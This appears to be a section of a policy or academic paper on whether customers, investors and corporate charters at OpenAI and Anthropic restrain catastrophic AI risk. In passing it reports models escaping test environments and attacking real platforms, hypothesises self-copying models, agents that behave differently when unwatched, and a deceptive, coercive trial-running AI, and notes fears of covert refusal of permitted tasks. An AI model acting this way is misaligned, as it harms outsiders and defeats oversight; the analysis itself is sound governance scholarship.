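The best evidence of how customers behave comes from a dispute in early 2026. Anthropic wanted assurances that the US military would not use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for autonomous weapons. The Pentagon refused, and Anthropic lost its contract on Friday 27 February. OpenAI took its place in a deal worth up to $200 million (Quiroz-Gutierrez, *Anthropic's Claude overtakes ChatGPT in App Store as users boycott*, 2026). By Saturday, Claude was the most downloaded app in the United States (Axios, *Claude dethrones ChatGPT as top U.S. app after Pentagon saga*, 2026).

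*ChatGPT Uninstalls Surge Amidst Deal With US Department of War* (Lee, 2026) reports figures from the app analytics firm Sensor Tower. On that Saturday, Americans removed ChatGPT from their phones almost four times as often as the day before. Claude's American downloads rose 37% on Friday and another 51% on Saturday, and on Monday they passed ChatGPT's for the first time.

Far fewer people changed their habits than these figures suggest. ChatGPT's daily American users fell by 13% on the Saturday, but part of the drop may have been an ordinary weekend dip, since the number was only 2% lower than a week earlier. ChatGPT's mobile audience was still about 60 times as large as Claude's. Google had no part in the dispute, yet downloads of Gemini also rose faster than usual, so some people may have wanted to leave OpenAI more than they wanted to join Anthropic.

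Claude was also gaining customers before the dispute. 9to5Mac reported that it first entered the App Store's top ten on 13 February, after Super Bowl advertisements that drew on OpenAI's decision to put adverts in ChatGPT. EMARKETER's *Claude's paid subscriber surge reveals competitive shift in consumer AI* dates the steepest rise in new subscribers to late January through February, and attributes it to new products and marketing as well as the Pentagon dispute.

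The growth lasted. By mid-May, about 75% more consumers were paying for Claude than in January, according to card data in The Next Web's *Claude is winning over paying consumers in a market ChatGPT has owned* (2026). YipitData's *ChatGPT Subscribers Paying for Claude Had Lower Retention* followed 2,439 people who paid for both services in December 2025. Six months later, about two-thirds still paid for both, while 24.7% had kept only Claude and 5.0% only ChatGPT. These people were already paying for Claude before the dispute began, so product quality could explain their choice as easily as Anthropic's conduct.

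Legal form does not explain this well. Both companies were public benefit corporations with a nonprofit or a trust above them, yet customers treated them in opposite ways. TechRadar's *The 'QuitGPT' movement is targeting ChatGPT with a boycott* describes organisers who objected to conduct, specifically political donations by OpenAI's leaders and government contracts.

Legal form might still have influenced the conduct, as Ofer Eldar and Mark Ørberg argue in *Anthropic, Pentagon Standoff Shows Why AI Company Design Matters* (Bloomberg Government, 2026). They think OpenAI could present military revenue as money for its foundation's charitable work, whereas Anthropic could not justify it that way because the company exists mainly to develop AI safely. If they are right, customers rewarded conduct shaped by a legal form they didn't know about, much as families might recommend a kind nursing home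 without knowing it is a nonprofit. But the two chief executives' views could explain the difference just as well, and a single dispute is not enough to show which explanation is right.

### When the buyer does not want the constraint

Governments can check more than other buyers can. By the end of 2024, OpenAI and Anthropic had agreed to let the US government's AI Safety Institute test their models directly. Wang and colleagues found no similar agreement at the other 14 companies. A defence ministry can also write its own tests and is large enough to insist on them.

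The Pentagon worried about hidden flaws in Claude and labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk, which allowed it to remove Claude from its systems and bar the product from defence work. In September 2026 a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the label by two votes to one. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the department reasonably feared Anthropic might secretly design Claude to refuse tasks that the contract allowed (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). A month earlier, a judge in California had found a parallel label to be unlawful retaliation (Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was 'illegal and baseless'*).

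This case reverses Hansmann's argument. Families like a limit on a nursing home's profit because it encourages the good care they want. The Pentagon wanted fewer restrictions on how it used the model, so a seller with strong commitments looked less reliable to it. Two years earlier, McDonnell and Rozenshtein (2024), in *The Promise and Perils of Nontraditional Corporate AI Governance*, had suggested that governments could favour developers with stronger governance when awarding contracts, but that would work only if the government wanted the same restraint as the developer.

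In March, a lawyer for Anthropic told a court that more than 100 business customers had also expressed doubts about continuing to work with the company, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic Tells Judge Billions at Stake If US Shuns AI Tool*. ArcaMax reported that one financial firm had paused talks over a $50 million contract. The lawyer had reason to stress the damage, since the company was asking the court to act urgently. Still, these customers were apparently reacting to the government's label, not to new information about whether Claude was safe.

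### What business buyers weigh

Companies choosing an AI supplier mostly look for things they can test or write into a contract. Futurum's *AI Expertise Beats Price* (2025) reports a survey of 876 decision-makers, of whom 52% chose AI expertise as a leading criterion, 51% data handling and privacy, and 45% price. Only 17% chose expertise in regulatory compliance. Legal form is not among the published criteria, perhaps because the survey didn't ask about it.

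Commentary in Fortune (2026) on another survey describes buyers who want to see a product work on their own data before they commit, and who often doubt whether they will renew. A law firm can test a model on a thousand old contracts, count its mistakes, and switch suppliers the next year if a rival does better. In its ability to judge quality, such a customer is closer to a buyer of garden chairs than to the family of a nursing home resident.

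A trial is less useful for finding rare failures or weak security, where a false claim could be expensive. The Next Web reported that in June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to shut down its two most powerful models over a disputed method of bypassing their safeguards, three days after one of them launched. A business that had already built a product on that model would have suddenly lost its service. It might reasonably pay more for a developer whose safeguards it could rely on, but an audit or a promise of compensation would reassure it more directly than a charter.

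### Researchers choosing an employer

Researchers are better placed than customers to judge the value of a developer's legal form. They can read its charter and safety framework, and they often know people inside the company. But they cannot see before they join how managers behave when a worrying test result could delay a launch. A researcher who believes in a developer's mission may accept lower pay to work there, as in the theory of donated labour.

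McDonnell and Rozenshtein doubt that this gives constrained developers an advantage. For-profit rivals can offer higher pay or the chance to build larger systems sooner, which may tempt even engineers who worry about the risks. When OpenAI's staff threatened to leave after Sam Altman's dismissal, many would probably have followed him to Microsoft, which had quickly hired him to rebuild the laboratory there. People who had joined because a nonprofit was in charge would hardly have wanted to work for an ordinary for-profit company. The threat may have been only a way to get Altman back, but it does not suggest that the staff were much attached to the nonprofit form.

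Hiring and retention figures alone would not show whether researchers value a strict legal form, because somebody who leaves Google for Anthropic may want more interesting work, shares that are rising in value or an employer that stood up to the Pentagon. OpenAI's 2025 restructuring offers a better test. If researchers do value a strict legal form, the share of candidates who accept OpenAI's offers should have fallen afterwards, compared with the share at rivals that offered similar pay.

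### Donors and investors

Donors fit Hansmann's theory best, and OpenAI started with them. According to The Fletcher School, it began in 2015 as a nonprofit laboratory that meant to make its findings public and free to use. Donors could not tell what an extra dollar would add to such research, so a ban on paying out profit was worth having. Their trust may have helped to found the laboratory, but their donations could not cover the computing power it needed next, and in 2019 OpenAI created a for-profit subsidiary, in which Microsoft initially invested $1 billion. Early donors also could not stop OpenAI from later removing the word "safely" from its mission statement.

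Investors are the group most certain to know a developer's legal form, because their lawyers read the documents before they invest. Unusual forms have not kept them away, although Altman said in 2025 that raising money might be easier if OpenAI were a "fully normal company". In 2024, while a nonprofit still controlled OpenAI, investors offered more than it needed for a $6.5 billion funding round that valued it at $150 billion. Anthropic filed for a stock market listing in June 2026 at a valuation of nearly $965 billion.

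These sums show that investors will tolerate a constraint on a very fast-growing company, not that they will pay extra for one. The 2024 investors may not have expected the constraint to last, since OpenAI was then reported to be planning to give up nonprofit control. An investor might value a limit on reckless decisions if a serious accident could destroy the company. But she can lose only her stake, however much the accident harms other people, so she has less reason than they do to pay for safety.

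## Catastrophic risk falls on people who are not customers

A nursing home that neglects a resident harms a paying customer, so her family has a reason to pay more for a home less likely to neglect her. If terrorists used an AI model to build a biological weapon, most of the victims would never have paid the developer anything. Economists call harm to people who neither buy from a firm nor fund it a negative externality, or third-party harm. *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (Weil, 2024) treats it as the core policy problem of advanced AI.

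A large enough catastrophe would hurt customers too. But a customer who switches to a more careful AI developer is still exposed to whatever other developers build, whereas a family that moves a resident to a better nursing home takes her away from the neglect. The customer's $20 a month hardly changes her own risk, so even if she is frightened, she has little selfish reason to pay extra.

*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) separates accidents that hurt customers from accidents that hurt third parties. If a company's AI coding agent introduces a bug that shuts down a customer's systems, the customer can take its business elsewhere. If a model being tested copies itself to outside servers and commits cybercrimes, there may be no customer involved. Trout reviews the economic literature and concludes that market pressure helps prevent the first type of accident, and that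 legal liability matters more for the second.

### The founder's choice when outsiders bear the harm

Glaeser and Shleifer's model can show the difference if we split m, the harm done by each unit of cost-cutting effort, into harm to buyers and harm to outsiders. This split is not in their article, and the numbers are invented. Suppose each unit does harm of 1 to buyers and 10 to outsiders, in thousands of dollars, with A at 5 and d at 0.8 as before.

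| Thousands of dollars | For-profit | Nonprofit |
|---|---|---|
| Harm to buyers | 1.00 | 0.64 |
| Harm to outsiders | 10.00 | 6.40 |
| Founder's payoff | 5.00 | 4.13 |

The founder chooses the for-profit form. Her payoff is 5 + 1 − 1 = 5 as a for-profit and 0.8 × 5 − 0.512 × 1 + 0.64 ≈ 4.13 as a nonprofit. Neither sum includes the harm to outsiders, so raising it from 10 to 10,000 would not change her decision. She would choose the nonprofit form only if the harm to buyers rose above about 2.79.

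The ban on taking profit would still restrain the founder if she accepted it, reducing harm to outsiders by more than a third. But buyers would pay only $360 more for the nonprofit's service, which is too little to make her accept the ban. Customers alone will therefore not reward a founder enough for adopting a nonprofit form that mainly protects other people.

The ban on distributing profit also protects outsiders only as a side effect, by reducing the reward for cost-cutting that happens to hurt them as well as customers. If a nonprofit laboratory's managers wanted to build powerful models as an end in itself, as some hospital managers want to treat more patients, the ban would not slow them down.

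*The Security Cost of Intelligence* (2026) models companies that deploy AI systems and reaches a related result about security breaches. In the model, a breach has probability p and costs the company L, but the total damage to society is (1 + e)L, where e is the harm to outsiders as a multiple of the company's loss. If p is 1%, L is $10 million and e is 4, the expected loss is $100,000 for the company and $500,000 for society. The company would go ahead with a deployment worth $300,000 to it, even though the expected harm to society is greater than that. The risk of a breach may make the company more cautious than it would otherwise be, but still less cautious than would be best for society.

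### Who might pay on outsiders' behalf

In the split example, outsiders would gain $3,600 from the nonprofit form. The founder would adopt it for about $1,090 in gifts or savings, which she could enjoy only as perquisites. Both sides could gain from a deal, but if the benefit is spread over 3,600 people, each gains $1 and has to contribute about 30 cents, and each would do better to let the others pay.

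Donors who care about strangers can partly overcome this, as they do when they pay for famine relief. Their gifts can influence a laboratory's legal form when it is founded, but can hardly compete with its profits later. A founder with $10 billion in annual profit would lose $2 billion a year by taking it as perquisites worth 80 cents on the dollar. Elon Musk's seed funding for OpenAI came to about $38 million, according to *Why the Organizational Form of Corporations Matters for AI Governance* on the CLS Blue Sky Blog.

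Donors may get more for their money from safety research that any developer can use. *The limits of liability* (Weil, 2024) describes such research as a public good, which markets tend to undersupply. Paying for it would protect outsiders without changing any company's legal form.

Staff could also make up the difference by working for less where they expect managers to be careful, partly out of self-interest, since a catastrophe could kill them too. But staff can push in either direction. Twelve former OpenAI employees told a court that removing the nonprofit's control would create pressure to "cut corners" on safety. Moran Ofir and Ronit Levine-Schnur argue in a CLS Blue Sky Blog post that the threat of losing staff helped reverse Sam Altman's dismissal in 2023.

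A government is the only large customer that is supposed to act for outsiders, and it could pay extra for a developer that protects them. The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic is a reason not to rely on this, because the Pentagon objected to Anthropic's limits. Governments can do more as regulators. In September 2026, US senators were debating whether to let the commerce secretary demand proof that developers were taking reasonable steps to prevent harm, according to Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026).

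Such a rule would apply to every developer, whatever its legal form or its customers' wishes. Legal form would still matter, because a regulator cannot watch everything. In *The Security Cost of Intelligence*, the regulator can restrict how much AI a company deploys but cannot directly control how hard the company works to defend it. A legal form that weakens the motive to skimp on unseen work could still help there.

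### Making developers pay for the harm

Liability gives the founder a reason to count outsiders' losses. Suppose the for-profit founder in the split example had to compensate outsiders for 2.5% of the harm. Each unit of cost-cutting would then mean 0.25 in damages on top of 1 in effort, so she would stop at 0.64, where the nonprofit founder stops. If she had to pay for 10% of the harm, she would stop at 0.25, and harm to outsiders would fall from 10 to 2.5. Even a weak liability rule can protect outsiders better than the ban on taking profit, if courts can enforce it.

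Courts are least able to enforce liability for catastrophes. A company cannot pay out more than it has, so it has little reason to worry about damage beyond that amount. Suppose a model has a one in 1,000 chance of causing $1 trillion of damage, an expected loss of $1 billion. A developer with $100 billion to lose faces an expected loss of only $100 million, and has no financial reason to spend more than that on removing the risk. In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, Weil argues that most of the expected harm from AI comes from disasters too large for compensation to be feasible.

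Weil proposes imposing extra damages after near misses, so that a developer pays for the risk it took while it still has the money. In his example, an AI system running a clinical trial deceives and coerces people into taking part, and 100 of them suffer $100,000 of harm each. The court also finds that deploying the system carried a 0.2% chance of a catastrophe costing $1 trillion. That is an expected loss of $2 billion, so each victim receives another $20 million.

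The sum is high enough only if the near miss was certain to happen. If the deployment had a 10% chance of causing one, the developer would expect to pay only $200 million, and the court would have to award ten times the original sum to match the risk. A jury would also have to estimate how likely the disaster was, even though it did not occur. Weil replies that regulators have to make the same estimate before they have seen how the system fails. A tax on risk would be harder still, because nobody can measure how much each of a developer's decisions adds to the risk as they can measure a ton of carbon dioxide. Weil accepts that near-miss damages will not work if a catastrophe is likely to come without warning, and that American courts usually require malice or recklessness before they award punitive damages.

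Compulsory insurance could make developers pay before anything goes wrong, because riskier companies would owe higher premiums. The economy is currently largely uninsured against AI catastrophes. Trout reports that existing policies almost always exclude war-like acts, nuclear harm and the failure of critical infrastructure, and puts the most commercial cover any company can buy at about $20 billion. Anthropic warned in its share prospectus that a catastrophic incident could exceed what insurers can cover (Sellers, 2026, *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big*).

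Trout asked whether developers could pay a $20 billion claim themselves. Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon clearly could. Most start-ups could not, though Anthropic might be an exception if it could raise the money from investors. Ortutay (2026) reports in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* that the company's stock market debut in November 2026 raised $81 billion, so the doubt about Anthropic is out of date. Inability to pay is now mainly a problem for smaller developers and for disasters costing far more than $20 billion.

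Trout favours requiring AI developers to insure against catastrophic risks only, preferably through one specialised insurer that they own together. Trout works for an AI insurance company, though the company did not fund the research. No commercial insurer could pay for human extinction, so insurance could reduce that risk only if the precautions it required against smaller disasters also helped prevent extinction.

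### When customers want the same safety

If the safety that customers want also prevents catastrophes, outsiders could benefit without anybody paying on their behalf. A company that gives an AI agent access to its accounts wants it to follow instructions and not hide its mistakes. The same qualities would make a more powerful system less likely to escape human control. If harm to buyers in the split example were 3 instead of 1, the founder would choose the nonprofit form, and outsiders would be safer even though no buyer had thought about them.

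Customer demand is a promising way to get reliable models but a poor way to prevent misuse. A customer planning a biological attack wants fewer safeguards, and safeguards that stop him may also annoy honest biologists by refusing their questions. Customers may therefore pay less for a model that protects outsiders better. They also have little reason to care about accidents during testing, before there is a product to buy. *Anthropic has delayed its next Claude model by at least six weeks* (Gangwar, 2026) recounts how some models have already broken out of their test environments and attacked real platforms such as Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models.

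Even where the two kinds of safety overlap, the cheapest way to satisfy customers may not prevent disasters. A developer could train an agent to stop making the errors that customers notice without changing how it behaves when nobody is checking. Weil mentions a similar possibility, that the most cost-effective ways to prevent small harms might do less to prevent the largest, but sees no strong reason to expect it. How far everyday reliability carries over to rare, extreme situations is a technical question, and nobody can answer it from sales figures.

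### Does a careful developer only lose ground to its rivals?

A founder might adopt a restrictive form anyway, out of concern for outsiders. But the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) warns that firms that invest heavily in reducing risk may fall behind firms that put speed first. If customers and investors then move to less careful rivals, outsiders may be hardly any safer.

How much one developer's caution reduces total risk depends heavily on its rivals. Suppose five developers of equal size create equal risks, and one of them halves its own. Total risk falls by 10% if nothing else changes. If the careful developer shrinks to 5% of the market, and risk moves with market share, total risk is only 2.5% lower than at the start. But if the smaller developer also persuades its rivals to adopt a safeguard that cuts their risk by 10%, the total falls by 12%, mostly because of its influence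 on them.

A large enough disaster would hit rival developers too. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) models a race in which the danger falls on all the competitors as well as on outsiders. This shared danger may not persuade rivals to slow down, because a developer that does so bears the whole burden and remains exposed to everyone else's mistakes. An anonymous expert quoted in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of 272 experts' views, made this point about developers' own employees, each of whom is threatened by recklessness at every other company.

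Developers also share a reputation, so a serious accident at one careless company would damage the careful ones too. Trout compares such an accident to the one at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. This shared risk gives developers a reason to accept common standards, although each would prefer the others to bear the cost. *Bootstrapping Frontier AI Governance by Mutualizing Risk* (Dattani, 2026) proposes a mutual insurer that would put developers' own money at risk, enforce standards and review incidents. Several leading developers have voluntarily adopted some common safety measures, but the *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds limited evidence that these work in the long run.

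Anthropic has begun to test whether one developer's restraint spreads. On 30 November 2026 its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that it would delay training its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. It will also wait 14 days before using a new model to help improve later ones. Gangwar reports that the company wants its competitors to delay too. It is too early to know whether they will. Anthropic has just raised $81 billion, so it can bear a six-week delay more easily than most developers.

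Amodei accepts part of the displacement argument. He rejects a complete halt partly because authoritarian states might then build advanced AI first. He wants laws that bind all developers, including mandatory testing and a power to block models whose safety has not kept pace with their abilities. Anthropic had already drafted a bill that would let the government stop the release of a model that posed an imminent risk of killing or injuring more than 50 people or causing over $1 billion in damage, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Pitches AI Safety Bill to Lawmakers* (2026).

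A law of this kind would remove much of the disadvantage of being careful, at least within one country. But a developer's support for it is weak evidence of public spirit, because a company that already takes precautions gains when its rivals have to take them too. The argument from influence also has a weakness, because a developer that must stay near the front of the field to be heard has a reason to relax any limit that slows it down.

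An unusual legal form also does not determine which rules a developer will promote. OpenAI and Anthropic were both public benefit corporations, but OpenAI asked legislators to reduce what developers might owe to outsiders. In April 2026 it supported an Illinois bill that would have limited developers' liability for disasters such as the death or serious injury of 100 or more people, if the developer had published safety reports and had not caused the harm intentionally or recklessly (Quartz, 2026). Anthropic backed a different bill, which would have required public safety plans and incident reports. Experts told Fortune (2026) that the bill OpenAI supported was unlikely to pass.

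## What the charters of OpenAI and Anthropic bind

OpenAI and Anthropic have both written a duty to the public into their governing documents. How much that duty protects anyone depends on who may take the profits, who can enforce it, and how easy it is to remove.

### OpenAI's first two structures

Sam Altman, Elon Musk and others founded OpenAI in 2015 as a tax-exempt nonprofit funded by donations. In its certificate of incorporation, OpenAI promised technology that would "benefit the public". *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance*, a 2025 chapter in the *Harvard Law Review*, explains that the directors owed their duties to this purpose. Normally, only the directors and the state attorney general could sue to enforce those duties.

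OpenAI's for-profit subsidiary, created in 2019, could sell shares in its future profits. Staff moved to it from the nonprofit and also received equity, while the nonprofit's board kept control of everything. Investors agreed to cap their returns at 100 times their investment, and OpenAI advised them on its website to view an investment "in the spirit of a donation". OpenAI also promised that licences for artificial general intelligence, which it defines as AI that outperforms people at most economically valuable work, would benefit the nonprofit and humanity instead of investors.

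A cap that high hardly weakens the incentive to make a profit. An investor who put in $10 million could take out up to $1 billion in cash. An extra dollar of profit is worth a full dollar to her unless her investment reaches the cap, in which case it is worth nothing. If she sees a 5% chance of reaching the cap, the dollar is worth 95 cents on average. In the nursing home example, a founder with that incentive would shade quality by 0.90, compared with 1 in a for-profit and 0.64 in a nonprofit. She would need to see a 20% chance of a hundredfold return before the cap restrained her as much as the nonprofit form did.

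The cap would also have sent most of the money to the nonprofit if AI made OpenAI immensely rich. But that promise to share the gains does little to make the company more careful before they arrive.

### The board that could not remove its chief executive

On 17 November 2023 the nonprofit's board dismissed Altman, saying that he had not been "consistently candid" with it. The board had the legal power to do this, and no shareholder could vote it out. It still agreed to reinstate him within four days, after nearly all the staff threatened to leave. Most of the directors who had dismissed Altman then left, and people from senior posts in government and the technology industry took most of their seats.

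Accounts of the board's reasons differ. Gioino (2026), in *Anthropic is about to sell a safety mission Wall Street can veto*, writes that safety worries reportedly played a part. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *Who Has the Power to Stop an AI Company?*, reports that an independent review blamed a breakdown in trust rather than safety concerns. The episode is therefore a poor test of whether a board would stop an unsafe product, and a better one of whether a nonprofit board can uphold an unpopular decision.

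Microsoft and the staff could each have destroyed OpenAI by leaving. Microsoft promised jobs to all of OpenAI's employees, and it owned the servers that OpenAI ran on. Altman had once told an interviewer that losing those servers would effectively paralyse OpenAI's work.

The staff also had money at stake. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* recounts that outside investors were backing out of plans to buy employees' shares and considering valuing the company's equity at zero. Three months after Altman returned, the investment firm Thrive Capital bought shares from employees at a price that valued OpenAI at $80 billion, up from $29 billion a year earlier. (The chapter calls this a rise of nearly 300%, but it is about 176%.) The money does not prove why the employees signed, since they may also have admired Altman or feared for their projects. But the ban on taking profit covered only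 the nonprofit's directors, not the employees they feared losing.

### What OpenAI accepted in 2025

In October 2025 OpenAI turned its commercial arm into a public benefit corporation and removed the cap on investors' returns. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, holds 26% of the corporation's shares and can appoint and remove all its directors.

The attorneys general of California and Delaware reviewed the plan. Stokel-Walker reports that a memorandum with California's attorney general secures the foundation's power over directors. It also lets the foundation's Safety and Security Committee require changes to safety procedures, and the committee can halt a release even if the model meets the company's safety thresholds. Delaware's review covered the committee's independence. The committee's chair, Zico Kolter, sits on the foundation's board but not on the company's.

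These terms are easier to enforce than a general promise to benefit humanity, because an attorney general can easily check whether the foundation still appoints the directors. The conditions are not permanent, though. Jesse Fried, a Harvard law professor whom Gioino interviewed, would not be surprised if OpenAI asked the attorneys general to relax them should its structure make a stock market listing difficult.

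The foundation's stake also gives its directors a reason to want profit. If the company paid out $1 billion, $260 million would go to the foundation and $740 million to investors and staff. The directors could not keep any of the $260 million, but they could do more charitable work with it. Ellen Aprill, a tax law scholar, told Stokel-Walker that many of them also sit on the company's board and that "it's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits". Fried also complains that Altman selected the current board. The foundation's appointment of Paul Christiano in September 2026 partly answers these concerns, because he attends the company's board only as an observer without a vote.

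Elon Musk, an early OpenAI donor, tried to enforce the original mission in court. In 2024 he sued Altman and the company, alleging that they had betrayed the nonprofit by working with Microsoft to make money from its technology. Gioino reports that a federal jury ruled against him on 18 May 2026. Musk also owned a competing AI developer, so he was not a typical donor. Few typical donors could have paid for such a case, and the attorneys general remain the most credible outside enforcers of OpenAI's mission.

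### Anthropic's five kinds of share

Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic and never organized it as a nonprofit. According to its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus for its share offering, Anthropic is a public benefit corporation whose stated purpose is to develop and maintain advanced AI responsibly for humanity's long-term benefit. Its shares began trading on 19 November 2026. Under the terms in the prospectus, the right to profits is separate from the right to vote.

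| Class | Main holders | Share of profits? | Votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors and the founders | Yes | One per share, but never more than 49.9% in total |
| N | Business partners such as Amazon and Google | Yes | None, except where the law requires them |
| T (one share) | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | No | Elects four of the seven directors |
| F (one share) | A company owned by the seven founders | No | 50.1% on general matters, including the other three directors |
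| E | Employees other than the founders | No | Only on certain limited matters |

The founders may keep profits like any other shareholder. *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that each owns about 240 million Class A shares. A company fund for public benefit holds another 846.8 million shares, or about 5% of the total. Each founder therefore owns about 1.4% of Anthropic, worth about $21 billion at the $1.5 trillion valuation that Reuters expected before the listing.

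Each founder has also pledged to give away 80% of this stake. Whether the pledge weakens her incentive to seek profit depends on how much she values giving. If a donated dollar is worth 75 cents to her, an extra dollar of profit is worth 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.75 = 0.8 dollars, the same as for the nonprofit founder in the nursing home example. If she values donating a dollar as much as spending it on herself, the extra dollar is worth a full dollar and the pledge does not restrain her. A founder devoted to her charities might even want profit more than one who planned to spend it on herself.

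The founders' voting power does not depend on how many shares they keep. If most of them cannot agree how to use the Class F share, its votes are split in the same proportions as those of the Class A holders. The share disappears once fewer than three of the seven have remained in the founders' company for 90 days. *Who controls powerful AI?*, a Reuters report carried by KSL, quotes Anthropic's explanation that the founders are "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission". Many founders without a social mission have kept control in a similar way. Lichtenberg notes that 15 of the 31 technology companies that went public in the United States in 2025 had more than one class of stock.

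### The trustees and their limits

The Long-Term Benefit Trust is the part of Anthropic that most resembles a nonprofit. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* describes it as an attempt to "fine-tune" corporate governance for the challenges of powerful AI. The trustees, who choose most of the company's directors, hold no shares in it, so they are under a kind of profit ban, while the owners remain free to make money. They serve one-year terms and elect their own successors. In October 2026 the trustees were Neil "Buddy" Shah of the Clinton Health Access Initiative, the security expert Richard Fontaine, the former central banker Ben Bernanke and the physicist Christopher Stubbs, and a fifth seat was empty.

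The trustees can do little except choose directors. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) points out that they have no authority over daily management or strategy. The trust receives advance notice of a few major steps, such as handing a sufficiently capable model to someone else, but it would have to act through the directors it elected.

The trust has also been slow to use this power. Jay Kreps, a director it had chosen, resigned in May 2026, and his seat was still vacant five months later, according to *Anthropic's corporate structure*, a post on the forum LessWrong (loops, 2026). During that time the trust's directors held only three of the six occupied seats, and the chief executive could break a tie.

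It is not obvious who would sue the trustees if they neglected the mission. An ordinary trust has beneficiaries who can go to court, but this one serves a purpose instead. The lawyers who helped design it said that Anthropic could enforce it, as could groups of stockholders who had owned enough of the company for long enough. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* describes this arrangement as curious. Shareholders have little reason to sue a trustee who let the company do something unsafe and profitable, though they might well sue one who cost them money.

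Listing the company made it easier for shareholders to sue the directors for neglecting the public benefit. They now need to own shares worth $2 million, instead of 2% of the company, which would cost about $30 billion. A few wealthy people who cared about safety could buy enough shares to sue, but they would probably lose because the law gives directors so much discretion.

Anthropic measures its own success too. Its *2026 Public Benefit Report* (2026) assesses progress on five goals, from solving the technical problems of safety to sharing AI's benefits, and ends with comments from the trust. Anthropic plans to publish one every year, which is more than Delaware law requires. But in *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (2026), experts told the Associated Press that the company has wide leeway in how it measures its benefit to society. The stated purpose is so broad that Anthropic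 could keep it while replacing its safety framework.

### Who can overrule the trust?

For most of the trust's life, outsiders knew that stockholders could overrule it but not exactly what that would take. The Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023), written by the trust's lawyers, called the trust "a kind of modest experiment" and said that overruling it would take a supermajority of stockholders, with the required size increasing as the technology became more powerful. A post, *Maybe Anthropic’s Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, complained that Anthropic had never shown that the trust could do anything stockholders disliked. When loops examined the company's charter in October 2026, it contained no way to override the trust without the trust's consent, so any such power had to be in the unpublished trust agreement.

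Those terms were still undisclosed on 22 October, according to a *Wall Street Journal* article in Bilanz, *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026). Four days later Anthropic filed the trust and founder agreements with its prospectus, according to *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026). Anthropic still withholds many commercial terms, including its chip prices and the revenue targets attached to Google's funding.

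According to the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the founders can overrule the trust if the employees join them. That protects the trust from a hostile investor, but it protects the mission less well from the founders and staff, who would be richer if the company grew faster.

The founders alone probably cannot remove the public benefit purpose, because the board would normally have to propose the change and the trust elects most of the board. The founders' 50.1% would meet Delaware's default threshold for dropping the status, unless Anthropic's own documents set a higher one. Stokel-Walker says changes to the overall structure need substantial agreement from several parties.

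Anthropic has also planned for its founders' departure. Once their special share is gone, the board will divide into three groups that face election in different years, so a hostile shareholder could not replace all the directors at once. If the trust's share passes to someone else, directors must still follow the rules on public benefit. KSL quotes the company as aiming to preserve "long-term flexibility", and customers might reasonably ask how much flexibility its commitments should allow.

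| | Who may receive profits | Who can enforce the mission | How it can be undone |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2015 | Nobody in control | Directors and the attorney general | Sale or conversion, with the value staying in charity |
| OpenAI, 2019 | Investors and staff, up to a cap | Directors and the attorney general | Restructuring, if the attorneys general do not object |
| OpenAI, since 2025 | Investors and staff without a cap, and the foundation | The foundation and two attorneys general | New terms with the attorneys general |
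| Anthropic, since its listing | All holders of Class A and N shares | The trust, by choosing directors; shareholders with large enough stakes | Founders and employees together can overrule the trust |

### Who would stop a release?

Suppose a new model shows an ambiguous warning sign a week before launch, and a delay would cost hundreds of millions of dollars. At OpenAI, an internal advisory group assesses the risk and recommends safeguards. Altman, who runs the company, or someone he designates then decides whether the model is safe enough to release. The foundation's safety committee can overrule that decision, but only if it learns of the warning sign in time and is willing to confront Altman.

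Anthropic's chain of authority is harder to trace. Stokel-Walker writes that the prospectus does not make clear who has the final say over a dangerous model, and the law scholar Kevin Frazier told him that he had seen no explicit requirement to defer to the board. The board's safety and risk committee consists of two directors whom the trust chose. If management insisted on launching a dangerous model, the directors could replace the chief executive, and if they did not, the trustees could replace four of the directors.

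OpenAI's documents therefore contain a more definite power that outsiders can cite, while Anthropic's do more to separate the people who choose directors from the company's profits. Frazier called Anthropic's reliance on five individuals "a gamble of sorts" on their character, and much the same is true of OpenAI's reliance on its committee.

### Staff, suppliers and amoral drift

The economists Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales call it "amoral drift" when a company with social aims gradually gives them up under market pressure. In their explanation, this can happen even when shareholders care about the harm a company does. Suppose a bidder who plans to abandon the company's safety work offers a shareholder $10 above the market price for her share. She would give up $500 to prevent this if the choice were hers alone. But if her share has only one chance in 1,000 of deciding the outcome, she feels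 responsible for just 50 cents of the harm, so she sells. Directors who expect such bids may abandon the safety work themselves to keep their jobs.

Anthropic's founders closed this route by ensuring that public investors can never hold a majority of the general votes. OpenAI's foundation closes it by choosing all the directors. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* argues that both companies guarded against the wrong people. It calls employees and suppliers with large equity stakes "superstakeholders", because they want profit as much as any shareholder and can also cripple the company by leaving.

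Employees and lenders who hold no equity often prefer caution, because they lose their jobs or their money if a risky plan fails and gain little if it succeeds. Equity gives them a share of the success. Young companies pay in equity because they have little cash, and AI developers need unusually scarce staff and enormous computing power.

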